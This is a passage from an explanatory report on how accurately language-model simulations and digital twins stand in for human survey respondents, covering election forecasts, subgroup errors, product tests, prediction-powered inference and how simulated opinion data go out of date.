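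Other changes did little or made things worse. When Morris and colleagues added current news to the prompts, the model used the national percentages in it as a guide to how every individual should answer. Combining a GPT model with a Claude model left the average error about the same, which suggests models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

Part of the error came from the researchers' estimates of the simulated people's party, past vote and other political traits, which missed the real percentages by about 3.6 points on average. The researchers attribute the remaining 3.0 points to the language model. This split is rough, since errors at one step can cancel or amplify errors at another, but it suggests that better human data about the people being simulated could help as much as a better model.

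Smith and colleagues (2026) at Pew Research Center, which does not sell simulations, reached a similarly negative conclusion. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* compared synthetic surveys of digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

### Election forecasts

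A model may do well on an old survey because the results were in its training data. Trump's approval is an easy case, since pollsters have published thousands of results on it. Elections that haven't happened yet are a stricter test, because their results can't be in the training data and the official count later provides an independent check.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), by the same researchers as the four earlier studies, reports such a test on 14 competitive Senate races. The researchers created 1,000 simulated voters per state, asked GPT-6 how likely each was to vote for each side, and froze the forecasts five weeks before election day. They compared these with polling averages from the same date, so changes during the last five weeks of the campaign could affect the accuracy of both.

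The simulation missed the margin between the two parties by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the polling averages. These figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. The simulation correctly predicted nine of the 14 winners, compared with ten for the polls.

The polls were slightly more accurate than the simulation. Much of the gap arose because the simulation was too favorable to Republicans by an average of 5.7 points, compared with 3.8 for the polls. After removing each method's average lean, the typical errors are about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls, a difference that could easily be luck with only 14 races. The vote counts were also still preliminary.

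However, Verasight adjusted its simulated population to match the 2024 election results and Pew's figures on how many Americans identify with each party. Since most states don't change their politics completely in two years, some of the simulation's accuracy comes from real votes.

A simulation of the 2026 House elections leaned the other way. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, gave their simulated voters biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, news to read. The model then went through several steps intended to imitate how a person answers a survey question. Compared with profiles with only demographic traits, these additions moved the estimate toward the Democrats, the direction the polls suggested, but much too far. The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, against 8.7 in the polling average.

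The polls used for this comparison may have been wrong. If House polls underestimated the Democrats by as much as the Senate polls did, the simulated lead would still have been about six points too large. The estimate also comes from a single week, and Jonaitis and colleagues say it doesn't establish how well the method predicts.

The Senate and House results suggest that the direction and size of a simulation's partisan bias depend on how researchers build it. Subtracting the same amount from every simulation may therefore correct one and make another worse.

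### Groups within the public

A simulation can match the national percentage and still make large errors about groups. For example, if half the public belongs to each party, and 90% of one party and 10% of the other support a policy, national support is 50%. A simulation that estimates 75% and 25% also gives 50% nationally, but it is wrong by 15 points about each party.

Something similar happened in Verasight's fourth study, where the average error was 6.6 points for the whole public, but 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulated Democrats and Republicans were both less partisan in their views than real ones. The Senate simulation also made the political differences between demographic groups too small, though it usually got their direction right, with a correlation of 0.79 between its estimates and those of the CNN Voter Poll.

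In the report chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Pew's researchers write that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because how researchers collect answers can push the error in either direction. If 65% of a group approves of something, a model that gives every member the most likely answer will report 100% approval. Morris and colleagues avoided this by asking for probabilities, but they estimated each simulated person's party, ideology and past vote separately. If those traits matched less closely than they do in real people, some simulated Republicans would have had liberal views or a Democratic voting history, and the parties would have looked too similar. This explanation is a guess, though the example in Verasight's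 appendix, a "very liberal" independent who didn't vote in 2024, is suggestive.

A market researcher or a campaign can't safely use simulated subgroup breakdowns as it would those from a large poll. Verasight's first simulation was off by about 15 points on average for Black and Hispanic respondents, and by up to 30 points for some small groups. Its fourth simulation was better on race, with errors mostly in the high single digits.

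Simulations have been inaccurate for independents for much longer. According to Sleegers's overview, the original GPT-3 simulation by Argyle and colleagues reproduced vote choice well overall but failed for independents. Four years later, with a far stronger model, Verasight's Senate simulation was least accurate among young voters, independents who didn't lean toward a party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. A loyal Republican's vote is much easier to predict than that of a 22-year-old who skipped the last election, because party loyalty reveals far more about vote choice than age and turnout do. A stronger model can't improve predictions much for people like the 22-year-old without better information about them.

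Recht describes a related problem in which simulations may reproduce the average for a category of people but show no diversity within it. He jokes that language models predict the same answers from all computer science professors in their forties who write a blog. He also wonders whether the fault lies with the model or with the questions, because a "person with demographics" is a strange thing to ask about.

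### Individuals

The most encouraging figure about individuals is 85%, from the first version of the digital twins that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews. As Toubia and colleagues explain, those twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The score is a ratio:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the twin matches ÷ share of answers the person repeats.

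If people repeat 80% of their answers and the twins match 68%, the score is 68/80, or 85%. Readers can easily mistake this score for the share of answers the twins get right, even though the twins get almost a third wrong.

The newer twins, which also have each person's survey answers, score 92% (72.8 ÷ 79.5). By the same calculation, simulations given only a demographic profile score 76%, so the long interview and the questionnaires together added about 16 points. According to Sleegers's overview, the original twins had no advantage in the economic games.

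A simulation with little information about a person can score well because many survey questions have a popular answer. Suppose 90% of people say yes to a question. A simulation that also has 90% saying yes, but picks them at random, will match 82% of individuals (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even though it has no information about who said no.

Researchers use the respondent-level correlation to measure how well a simulation predicts which individuals answer above or below the average. It is zero in the example above. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured it across 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They preregistered the studies, recording their plans in advance so that they couldn't quietly choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. The twins were based on people who had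 answered more than 500 questions.

The average correlation was weak, at 0.20, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers were only modestly more accurate than those the same language model gave with no information about the individual, when it gives much the same answer for everyone.

Peng and colleagues list five ways in which the twins distort human behavior. The twins rely too heavily on what is typical of a person's group (stereotyping) and differ too little from one another (insufficient individuation). They also represent some kinds of people better than others and have ideological biases. Finally, they are "hyper-rational", meaning that their judgment is more orderly than real people's. This would be a serious fault in a study of mistakes. For example, a bank that wants to know whether customers will misunderstand a loan agreement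 won't learn much from simulated customers who read it carefully and get the arithmetic right.

A normalized accuracy of 85% or more and a correlation of 0.20 can both be correct, because only normalized accuracy gives credit for predicting what most people say. The tests also used different questions. The General Social Survey has asked Americans about many of the same subjects for decades, and some answers came up in the interviews that Park and colleagues used. A model has less information to draw on for a new experiment on hiring algorithms. Neither figure reliably indicates how well a model will do on the other kind of task, so a buyer of digital twins should ask for both.

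### Customers and product tests

Companies often don't need to know what each customer thinks. A company that wants to drop the worst 15 of its 20 ideas for a new shampoo only needs a roughly correct ranking. Simulation has some of its best results on this kind of task. In the Colgate-Palmolive study of personal-care products, the simulation achieved 90% of the reliability that human results show when they are repeated, according to Sleegers's overview *Synthetic respondents*. Like the 85% for twins, this score is relative to human consistency. But it measures the ranking of products, so it doesn't show whether the model can distinguish one customer from another.

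According to the same overview, the simulated answers covered too narrow a range to measure demand in absolute terms. For example, if people's average interest in ten products ran from 2.5 to 4.5 on a five-point scale, and the simulated averages ran from 3.4 to 3.6 in the same order, the ranking would be perfect, but a company could not tell that interest was high in the first product and low in the last. Sleegers also summarizes a test by Kaiser and colleagues in which models roughly reproduced the ranking of consumer preferences but were too positive about the products. Excess positivity is a serious flaw in market research because one of the main purposes of such research is to stop companies from launching products that nobody wants.

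Repeating a simulation does not reveal such faults. Steffen Jahn, a marketing researcher at Martin Luther University Halle-Wittenberg, and three colleagues repeated a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. They collected three samples of people through Prolific and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. For some datasets, the model generated a batch of respondents from a single prompt. For others, it created respondents one after another, or invented a diverse set of characters and expanded it into a larger sample. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post about the study on the blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, reports that the simulations could become surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results without matching human results equally well.

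Bisbee and colleagues reported that results changed when they ran the same prompt again months later. Stability over three weeks is a less demanding test, but if newer methods make simulations more stable, users will need to be more careful about what they infer from that stability. Agreement between two surveys of different people is some evidence that neither result was a fluke, but two runs of the same simulation can agree because they share the same mistake.

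Simulated interviews and user tests are harder to score, because there is often no percentage or ranking to compare. A company interviews customers partly to hear about problems it hadn't thought of. In Verasight's results on questions with several possible answers, the model almost never chose some options that more than 5% of people chose. Simulated customers in a product test might likewise never mention a complaint that 5% of real customers have. A simulation could rank shampoos accurately and still have this problem. To check, a company could interview real customers separately, list the problems they raise, and count how many also come up in the simulated interviews.

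### Commercial interests

Many of the organizations that publish these tests sell either surveys or simulations. Verasight sells surveys of real people, and the web page for its June study ends its pitch with the line "Serious questions deserve serious data." Pew is a nonprofit, but it runs a large human panel and says that speaking to the public is essential to measuring public opinion. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* describes the company's own simulations as competitive with opt-in panels, which it says typically have errors of five to six points. It reports an error below five points for 19 of more than 40 surveys, which it calculates as 48%.

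Verasight calls an average error of 6.6 points a failure, while StatSocial presents similar errors, of around five or six points, as competitive. Much of the disagreement is about how much error a customer can tolerate. A six-point error is too large for a question on which the public splits 52 to 48, but it might not matter to a company that only wants to know whether an idea appeals to most people or hardly any.

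A commercial interest is less of a problem when outsiders can check the work. Verasight published its prompts, question wordings and errors for all 16 questions, and finalized its Senate forecasts before anyone could know the results. It could still have built a weaker simulation than a specialist would, and firms that sell simulations could respond by finalizing their own forecasts of the same races in advance. When a company reports an average over surveys it has already seen, readers would want to know how it picked the surveys and whether its model could have learned the results in training.

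### Does accuracy depend on existing human data?

Morris and colleagues conclude that simulation works only on "the questions everyone already polls". If they are right, simulations are most accurate where they are least useful, because people can already look up recent polls on those questions. Anyone who wants to know Trump's approval, for example, can find last week's polls of real people for free. A fair test would compare a simulation with existing polls as well as with the final human result.

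The two most accurate results in their study fit this conclusion, as do the poor results on zoning and Venezuela. But another explanation is possible. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and the vote for Congress. A model given these three facts about a person hardly needs to have seen any polls on the subject to predict their answers. How much someone has heard about Venezuela depends more on whether they follow the news.

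The other questions suggest that both explanations matter. Americans have argued about single-payer health care and statehood for Washington for years, yet the simulation missed by 6.5 and 8.8 points. It did better on the military operation in Iran, a more recent subject that divides people by party. Deportation is also a partisan issue that pollsters often ask about, but the error was 9.2 points. The wording may have made that question harder, because it specified deporting all undocumented immigrants regardless of whether they had committed other crimes or how long they had lived in the country. A model's training data can include hundreds of polls about immigration but few that asked exactly this. With only 16 questions, which also differ in number of answer options, it isn't possible to tell how much each factor contributes.

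There is also evidence that models can do more than repeat published findings. Recht, who is generally skeptical of silicon sampling, cites work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which language models predicted, with surprising accuracy, the results of randomized trials published in 2026, which the models could not have read. However, predicting the effect of a treatment is a different task from predicting what percentage of the public holds an opinion.

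A simulation will probably do well when the answer follows from stable traits the model has information about, and when people have answered very similar questions before. These conditions fit a routine tracking survey or another variety of toothpaste better than a new kind of product or last week's news. The simulation produces confident, plausible percentages in every case, so users can't tell from the output which ones to trust. Verasight could tell its good results from its bad ones only because it had already asked people all 16 questions.

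## How much human data can a simulation save?

Simulations with current models usually save very little human data. When researchers combine simulated and human answers in a way that keeps the result valid for people, the simulation typically adds as much precision as interviewing 1% to 14% more people. The saving could be much larger if models got better at predicting which individuals will answer above or below the average. Matching the average more closely would help less, because a modest number of human answers can already correct errors in it.

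### Why extra simulated respondents don't help

Suppose 40% of the public supports a policy, but a model's simulated people support it 60% of the time. With 1,000 simulated answers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With 100,000 answers the margin is 0.3 points, so a researcher would report support between 59.7% and 60.3% and be wrong by 20 points. The extra answers measure the model's prediction more precisely, but they contain no information about people beyond what was already in the model and the prompt. This is why Verasight's simulation was hardly more accurate with 5,000 respondents than with 500.

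Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate the problem with the same two percentages. With six or fewer simulated answers, the confidence interval (the range that should contain the true figure) is too wide to be useful. With about 18 or more, it is so narrow that it misses the true figure.

Huang and colleagues choose how many simulated answers to use by looking at similar questions that people have already answered. For each of these questions, they build an interval from the first simulated answer, then from the first two, and so on, and check whether each interval contains the human average. They then pick the largest number of answers at which the intervals still rarely miss that average. For yes/no questions, they interpret this number as how many real people would provide as much information as the model. If the number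 is 50, the model supports conclusions about as precise as those from a poll of 50 people, with a margin of error of around 14 points, even if a company runs it a million times. The method needs human answers to all of the old questions and only works if the new question resembles them.

### Substituting answers or correcting them

For studies meant to confirm a hypothesis, Hullman and colleagues prefer calibration to treating simulated and human answers as interchangeable. They take two requirements for interchangeability from econometric work by Ludwig and colleagues. First, the model must not have seen the questions in training, or its success on them will overstate how well it does on new ones. Outsiders can seldom check this because companies rarely publish the training data of their largest models.

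Second, the model's errors must be unrelated to the variables the study examines. In a study of how much Democrats and Republicans give to charity, for example, a model might guess $5 too high for every Democrat and $5 too low for every Republican. With equal numbers of each, the average error would be zero, but the estimated difference between the parties would be off by $10. Even a highly accurate model can have this problem. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a language model labeled 90% of cases correctly, yet an analysis using its labels was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher who knew enough about the human answers to be sure that the second condition holds would have little reason to simulate them.

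A good record on past experiments is also weak evidence, because a model that finds effects almost everywhere will reproduce most of the real ones. In a test on 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But, depending on the model, they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

Calibration needs neither condition, because researchers measure the model's errors on the question they are studying. The result is valid even if the predictions are poor, although poor predictions won't save much human data.

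### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known way to do this is prediction-powered inference. Suppose a pollster has interviewed 1,000 people about a policy and has census records for a million others. The pollster then takes these steps:

1. Have a model predict each interviewed person's answer from traits such as age and education, without showing it what they said.
2. Have the same model predict an answer for each of the million people in the census records, from the same traits.
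3. Average the million predictions.
4. For each interviewed person, subtract the predicted answer from the real one, and average these differences.
5. Add the two averages together.

In symbols, if Y is a person's real answer and f is the model's prediction,

estimate = (mean of f over the census records) + (mean of Y − f over the interviewed people).

Suppose 52% of the interviewed people approve of the policy, and the model predicts 58% for those same people and 57% for the census records. The estimate is 57 + (52 − 58), or 51%.

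The model's bias cancels out. If it had predicted 20 points more approval for everyone, both of its averages would be 20 points higher and the estimate would still be 51%. The one-point difference between the two averages suggests that the interviewed people happened to include slightly more of the types who approve than the public does, so the pollster lowers the human result by one point. Survey statisticians have used this logic since at least the 1970s, as Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*. It is also common outside survey research. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the example of environmental monitoring, where satellite images provide predictions for nearly every location and costly field surveys provide the ground truth for a few.

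A bad predictor can make the estimate noisier than the human answers alone. Newer versions of the method therefore multiply the predictions by a weight, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1:

estimate = human average − λ × (mean of f over the interviewed people − mean of f over the census records).

With λ = 1, the pollster gets 51% again. With λ = 0, the predictions have no effect and the estimate is the human average, 52%. Researchers usually choose the λ they expect to give the most precise estimate.

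Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, proposed using this approach to combine people and language models in social research, with the human subjects as the gold standard. When they applied it, they added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. According to Hullman and colleagues, this made the human sample worth at most 11,275 decisions.

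### The limit on savings

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use a formula for the most that predictions can improve the estimate of an average:

largest possible reduction in variance = ρ² / (1 + n/N).

Here ρ (rho) is the respondent-level correlation between people's real answers and the model's predictions. The number of people who answered is n, and N is the number of other people for whom the researcher has only predictions. Variance measures how much an estimate would change from one random sample to the next, and the margin of error is about twice the square root of the variance.

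With a model, researchers need human answers only to measure the variation in what people think that the model can't predict, rather than all of it. With the best weight, that part is 1 − ρ² of the total. The formula includes n/N because the average prediction also depends on chance if it covers only a few people. When N equals n, this term halves the saving. When N is a hundred times n, it reduces the saving by only 1%, so further predictions add almost nothing, however cheap they are.

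The effective sample size is the number of people who would provide the same precision without a model, and it equals n divided by one minus the reduction in variance. The table assumes 1,000 human respondents and unlimited predictions.

| Correlation (ρ) | Largest reduction in variance | What 1,000 people are worth | People needed to match 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 1,010 | 990 |
| 0.26 | 7% | 1,072 | 932 |
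| 0.50 | 25% | 1,333 | 750 |
| 0.85 | 72% | 3,600 | 278 |

Because the correlation is squared, weak predictions save almost no human data. The average correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins would make a sample of 1,000 people about as precise as a sample of 1,042. Even a correlation of 0.5 would only reduce the margin of error from 3.1 points to 2.7.

The correlation of 0.85 in the last row is a different measure from the 85% normalized accuracy of the first digital twins.

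A correlation of 0.85 may also be impossible to achieve for many questions, since people are often inconsistent and hard to predict. Wei and Zhu describe a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best models explained about 23% of the variation in material hardship, equivalent to a correlation of just under 0.5, and less of the variation in the other outcomes. Knowing people's party would make answers to some political questions much easier to predict, but a pollster would need it for everyone in the larger group, not just the people interviewed.

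### Twelve experiments with digital twins

Wang and colleagues tested how much human data digital twins could save, using the people and twins in Toubia and colleagues' dataset. They reconstructed 12 experiments, mostly classic tests of biases in judgment, that each compared two versions of a question. Each experiment therefore measures the difference between two groups, and a twin has to predict who answers unusually high or low compared with others who saw the same version.

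Across the 12 experiments, the median correlation of this kind was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, which caps the reduction in variance at 6.7%. The cap was 2.9% for the second-highest experiment and below 0.7% for the rest.

In the framing task, some people saw a choice described in terms of gains and others saw it in terms of losses. The wording changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' answers by 0.94. The twins reproduced the typical reaction to the wording, which would look like success to anyone comparing averages. But the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003, so the twins contained practically no information about who would answer higher or lower than others who read the same version. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the people who saw the same version would leave the average effect unchanged and the twins about as useful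 for saving human data.

In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' average effect was small and in the wrong direction. The experiment tested "proportion dominance", in which people judge saving lives differently depending on whether they read a percentage or a number. A researcher could correct that error with human answers, so these twins could save more interviews than the twins that got the framing effect nearly right.

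Wang and colleagues then asked whether twins could make up for missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its target. Making up even this small shortfall requires ρ² above 0.10, which means a correlation of at least 0.32. For each experiment, the researchers hid a random 10% of the human answers 500 times, at the studies' actual sizes. The twins never provided enough information to make up the difference.

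They sometimes succeeded in a smaller design, with 114 people out of a planned 128. The best experiment worked in 17.8% of attempts, the next best in 3%, and the rest in 1% or fewer. These successes depended heavily on luck. The smaller design required a correlation of about 0.33, so an experiment with a true correlation of 0.26 could pass only when the 114 people happened to make the twins look better than they were.

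These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is now well out of date. The tasks may also have been a poor match for the twins, because it isn't obvious why someone's personality or income would predict how they react to the wording of a gamble.

### A test that favored the model

To address both concerns, Wang and colleagues chose a subject where they expected personal information to help, and tested six models, including newer ones. In a 2020 study by Moore-Berg and colleagues, 1,056 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on scales from 0 to 100 and guessed how the other side would rate them. Each party greatly overestimated the other's hostility. The models were told each person's party, which is directly relevant to these answers.

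The correlations were higher than in most of the 12 experiments, but still low. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, at 0.22. The largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, from Qwen3.8-27B. With that reduction, 1,000 people would give an estimate about as precise as 1,074 people would without the simulation.

Even that figure depends on knowing the best weight for the predictions. The researchers calculated the weight from the full set of human answers, which a team trying to do fewer interviews wouldn't have. When they estimated it from only 115 people, adding Qwen3.8-27B's predictions made the variance 17.5% higher than with the human answers alone, and adding GPT-5.4's made it 7.6% higher.

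This second result is partly due to an unusually hard setup. The researchers measured the models' errors on Moore-Berg's participants but made predictions for the people in the twin dataset, who had never answered these questions. Any mistake in the weight is multiplied by the difference between the two groups' predictions. A pollster who draws both groups from the same population would have less trouble.

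The test also suggests what better models might change. From GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4, the average error in reproducing the human results fell by almost half, from 44.8 points to 23.3, but the correlation rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. The newer of two Qwen versions also had a smaller error, but its correlation was slightly lower. Stronger models now exist and may do better. But a company that advertises a more accurate average hasn't shown that its model can replace more interviews.

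### Where predictions save more

Wei and Zhu ran the largest test so far on ordinary survey questions, using 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 health questions from another large American survey. For the larger group, they used census survey records on more than three million people. On average, the best language model results had the same effect as adding less than 3% more respondents. For conventional statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys, the equivalent figures were 7.5% for the opinion questions and 12.2% for the health questions. The gain was far larger for a few health questions, including around 35% for how people rate their own health, which depends heavily on traits such as age and income.

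The conventional models did better because they had learned from people's earlier answers to the same questions, including those of about 47,000 respondents for the opinion survey. A language model can be useful for a new question, which has no earlier answers to learn from. When people rated their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with their answers, without any training on the question. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people and 0.46 after 1,000. The language model therefore predicted roughly as well as a conventional model trained on several hundred people's answers, but training a predictor is much easier than replacing the survey. Health ratings were also among the most predictable questions in the test.

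The most favorable result comes from outside survey research. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, reanalyzed an experiment on whether free access to scientific papers increases citations. They gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of abstracts from the same journal and asked which paper would be cited more, which was more creative, and other such questions. In one setting, the resulting scores improved precision as much as increasing the sample by nearly 50% would have. The abstracts contained a lot of information that the original analysis hadn't used, and the model turned it into numbers. A survey respondent's age, sex and education are already numbers or categories, so a language model has less to add.

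Lowe and colleagues also found that the model's predictions depended on how they asked for them. When they asked it directly which of about 1,000 criminal defendants would reoffend, it predicted that none would. Because this prediction was the same for everyone, it could not correlate with who actually reoffended. Asking the model to compare two defendants at a time produced scores that varied. Survey researchers could try the same method, since simulated respondents also tend to be too alike.

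Small gains can still be worth having if they are nearly free. Pew pays $11 per survey, so 72 extra respondents would cost about $800, while a few thousand predictions from a demographic profile can cost much less. Digital twins are harder to justify on cost because someone has to pay for the long questionnaires used to build them. Wang and colleagues leave that cost out of their calculations.

### Dividing a budget

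van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, describe software that works out how to divide money between people and predictions. In their example, a researcher has $5,000, a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. The best plan is to pay for 970 people and spend the remaining $150 on predictions for 7,500 others. The result would be about as precise as a survey of 1,900 people, but the example uses invented data in which the predictions are far better than any that Wang and colleagues found. Even so, 97% of the money goes to people. With realistic predictions the plan would look similar and the gain would be much smaller.

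Researchers also have to decide whether to use each human answer to fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that it predicts better, or to correct its predictions afterwards. They can't use the same answer for both, because the model will make an unusually small error on an answer it has already learned from, and the researchers would then underestimate its errors about everyone else.

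Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this tradeoff. They used 1,000 human answers from a national nutrition survey to estimate how many calories Americans eat per day. The error was lowest when they used 20% of the answers for training and 80% for correction. Using 80% for training gave the largest gain in precision, but the error was higher and the results were less certain. They recommend using most of the answers for correction, though the best split will vary with the survey and the budget.

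In a separate comparison, Krsteski and colleagues used only 100 human answers to correct simulated answers to the calorie question and two Pew opinion questions. Before correction, four ways of simulating answers missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, averaged over the three questions. After correction with a well-chosen weight on the simulated predictions, the errors were about 3% to 5%. This low error came largely from the 100 people, because the average weights on the predictions were only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05. Giving the predictions full weight made the estimates much less precise than using the human answers alone.

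With the chosen weights, the simulations raised the effective sample size by 1% to 14%, depending on the question and the method. But the gains shrank as Krsteski and colleagues collected more human answers. Hullman and colleagues suggest that by the time researchers have enough human answers to measure the model's errors reliably, they may be just as happy to use those answers alone. They think the extra effort of adding simulated answers is easier to justify for high-stakes topics with tight budgets, such as health interventions.

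### Which human answers will do

All of these savings depend on having human answers from the population the researcher wants to describe. If a company uses answers from Prolific participants to correct predictions based on census records, the correction will reflect the model's errors about the kind of people who join Prolific. Reweighting the sample can help if the company knows how Prolific participants differ from the public. Traits must also be defined the same way in both sources. If one records personal income and the other household income, the model's errors won't cancel.

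The human answers must be recent too, because they measure the model's error at the time people gave them.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't fix problems in the human survey itself. Wei and Zhu warn that it can't correct for nonresponse that the survey's own weights have missed. The corrected estimate will be wrong in the same way as the original survey, with a slightly smaller margin of error. Contamination by bots has a similar effect, because the method treats their answers as the truth and corrects the predictions to match them.

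A correction that works for the whole population may also fail for a group within it. When Krsteski and colleagues applied their overall correction to seven groups in the nutrition survey, the error fell for six of them, but for women, who made up about half the sample, it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. A survey of 1,000 may include only a few dozen people from a smaller group, too few to measure the model's error with any confidence.

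## What happens if organizations keep simulating and stop asking?

An organization that replaces its surveys with simulations may get good results for a while. But the simulations rely on answers people gave in the past, so their errors will probably grow as people change their minds. Organizations usually detect such errors by comparing the simulation with a new survey, which this one no longer runs. If enough others also stop running surveys, it will have no one else's results to compare with either.

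This section is a prediction, because statistics offices and pollsters still interview people and there is little sign that companies have given up human research on a large scale. Some steps in the argument also have much better evidence than others.

### How human data age

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow changes in opinion. The researchers assembled 10,360 pairs of results from two international survey programs. Each pair shows how people in one country answered the same question in two different years between 1985 and 2022. They then asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to predict the percentages for both years.

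If a model tracks changes in opinion, its prediction for 1999 should be closest to what people said in 1999, and its prediction for 2022 closest to what they said in 2022. Where opinion had changed, this happened in only 9% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model. In 80% to 87%, both predictions were closer to a single year's result. The test was fairly lenient, because Saha and colleagues first removed the quarter of questions that each model had the least information about.

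The models were especially poor at following political and economic change. On questions about democracy from one of the two programs, they predicted both years accurately for 71% of pairs when opinion was stable, but for only 17% when it had shifted a lot. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who thought army rule was a very bad way to govern fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. A company that tests a simulation on questions where opinion has hardly moved will therefore overestimate its accuracy.

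Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found much the same with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They used answers to ten World Values Survey questions to place 40 countries on a two-dimensional map. The dimensions are roughly how religious and traditional a society is and how much it values tolerance and self-expression over security. When the researchers named a country but no year, the models put it fairly close to its latest surveyed position. But the survey round that best matched a model's answer was, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Naming the year of the latest survey made almost no difference.

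The lag is probably smaller than these figures suggest. A model's answer can match the latest survey round or an earlier one, but never a later one, so random errors can only make the model look out of date. When Daryani and colleagues averaged over all the countries whose values had changed, every model's answers matched the latest round best. This bias doesn't affect their evidence on the size of changes. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models' predictions typically moved only 45% to 68% as far.

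Both studies cover changes that happened before the models were trained, so the models may have seen the survey results or articles about them. Predicting a change that happens after training should be even harder, unless someone gives the model new information. Neither study shows how fast a simulation gets worse. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) comes closer by simulating a yearly survey of cybersecurity staff from 2017 to 2025. The training data for one of its models, GPT-3.5-turbo, ended in 2021. No model followed the changes from year to year. The match with human answers was poor throughout but did not clearly get worse, perhaps because accuracy was already low.

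How quickly the data become outdated must also depend on the question. About a quarter of the pairs that Saha and colleagues collected showed almost no change, even though some were decades apart. About a fifth showed a large change, equivalent to at least 10% of people moving from one end of the answer scale to the other. A simulation could stay accurate for years on a stable question, but nobody can be sure in advance which questions are stable.

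Simulations can also show changes that never happened. When opinion was stable, the models Saha and colleagues tested still predicted a noticeable change in 30% to 36% of pairs. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulated people with real ones who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. The real people moved from one side of the scale to the other in 8.1% of cases, compared with 15% to 18% for several common ways of simulating respondents on a Qwen model. A new method reduced the simulated rate to 7.4%, so this fault looks fixable, but a simulated person who answers consistently may still be giving an outdated answer.

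### Detecting a six-point change

Suppose a company surveys the public, finds 50% support for a policy, and builds a simulation from the answers. Over the next few years support rises to 56%, but the simulation still gives 50%. A change of this size would not be unusual, since more than half of the pairs in ChronoCulture changed by the equivalent of 3% to 10% of people moving from one end of the scale to the other.

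If the company ran the simulation again, it would get 50%, which would match its last survey. A simulation from another vendor would also give about 50% if that vendor used the same past surveys. None of these checks uses anything people have said since they changed their minds.

A new survey would, provided it was large enough. The number of people needed to detect a gap of size d is approximately

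n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the share who support the policy. The 1.96 comes from the usual standard for statistical significance, which allows a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the survey 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. With p close to one half and a gap of 0.06, the company needs about 545 people.

If the company asked only 100 people, it would detect the gap about 22% of the time. Otherwise, the difference would not be statistically significant, and the company might well conclude that its simulation had passed the check. A small check can be worse than none if people treat it as proof that nothing has changed.

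Halving the size of a change quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Detecting a three-point change takes about 2,200 people, and detecting a one-point change takes nearly 20,000. If support rises by one point a year, a yearly survey of 545 people will probably miss the rise for the first few years.

These figures assume a simple random sample and honest, representative answers. A real survey would usually need more people because weighting makes the result less precise. The company would also need more people to find out whether opinion had changed since its last survey than to find out whether the simulation was wrong today. The earlier survey has its own sampling error, so each survey would need about 1,090 people.

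Still, the check is not very expensive. Morris and colleagues put the price of Verasight's panel at under $5 per interview, so 545 interviews would cost less than $2,725. At Pew's average payment of $11 per person, the same number would cost about $6,000, before recruitment and staff. One survey can also test dozens of predictions, although a company that tests 50 accurate ones should expect two or three to look wrong by chance. For a large company, cost alone is a poor reason to skip the check, but someone has to decide to do it while the simulation still appears to be working.

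### Agreement between simulations

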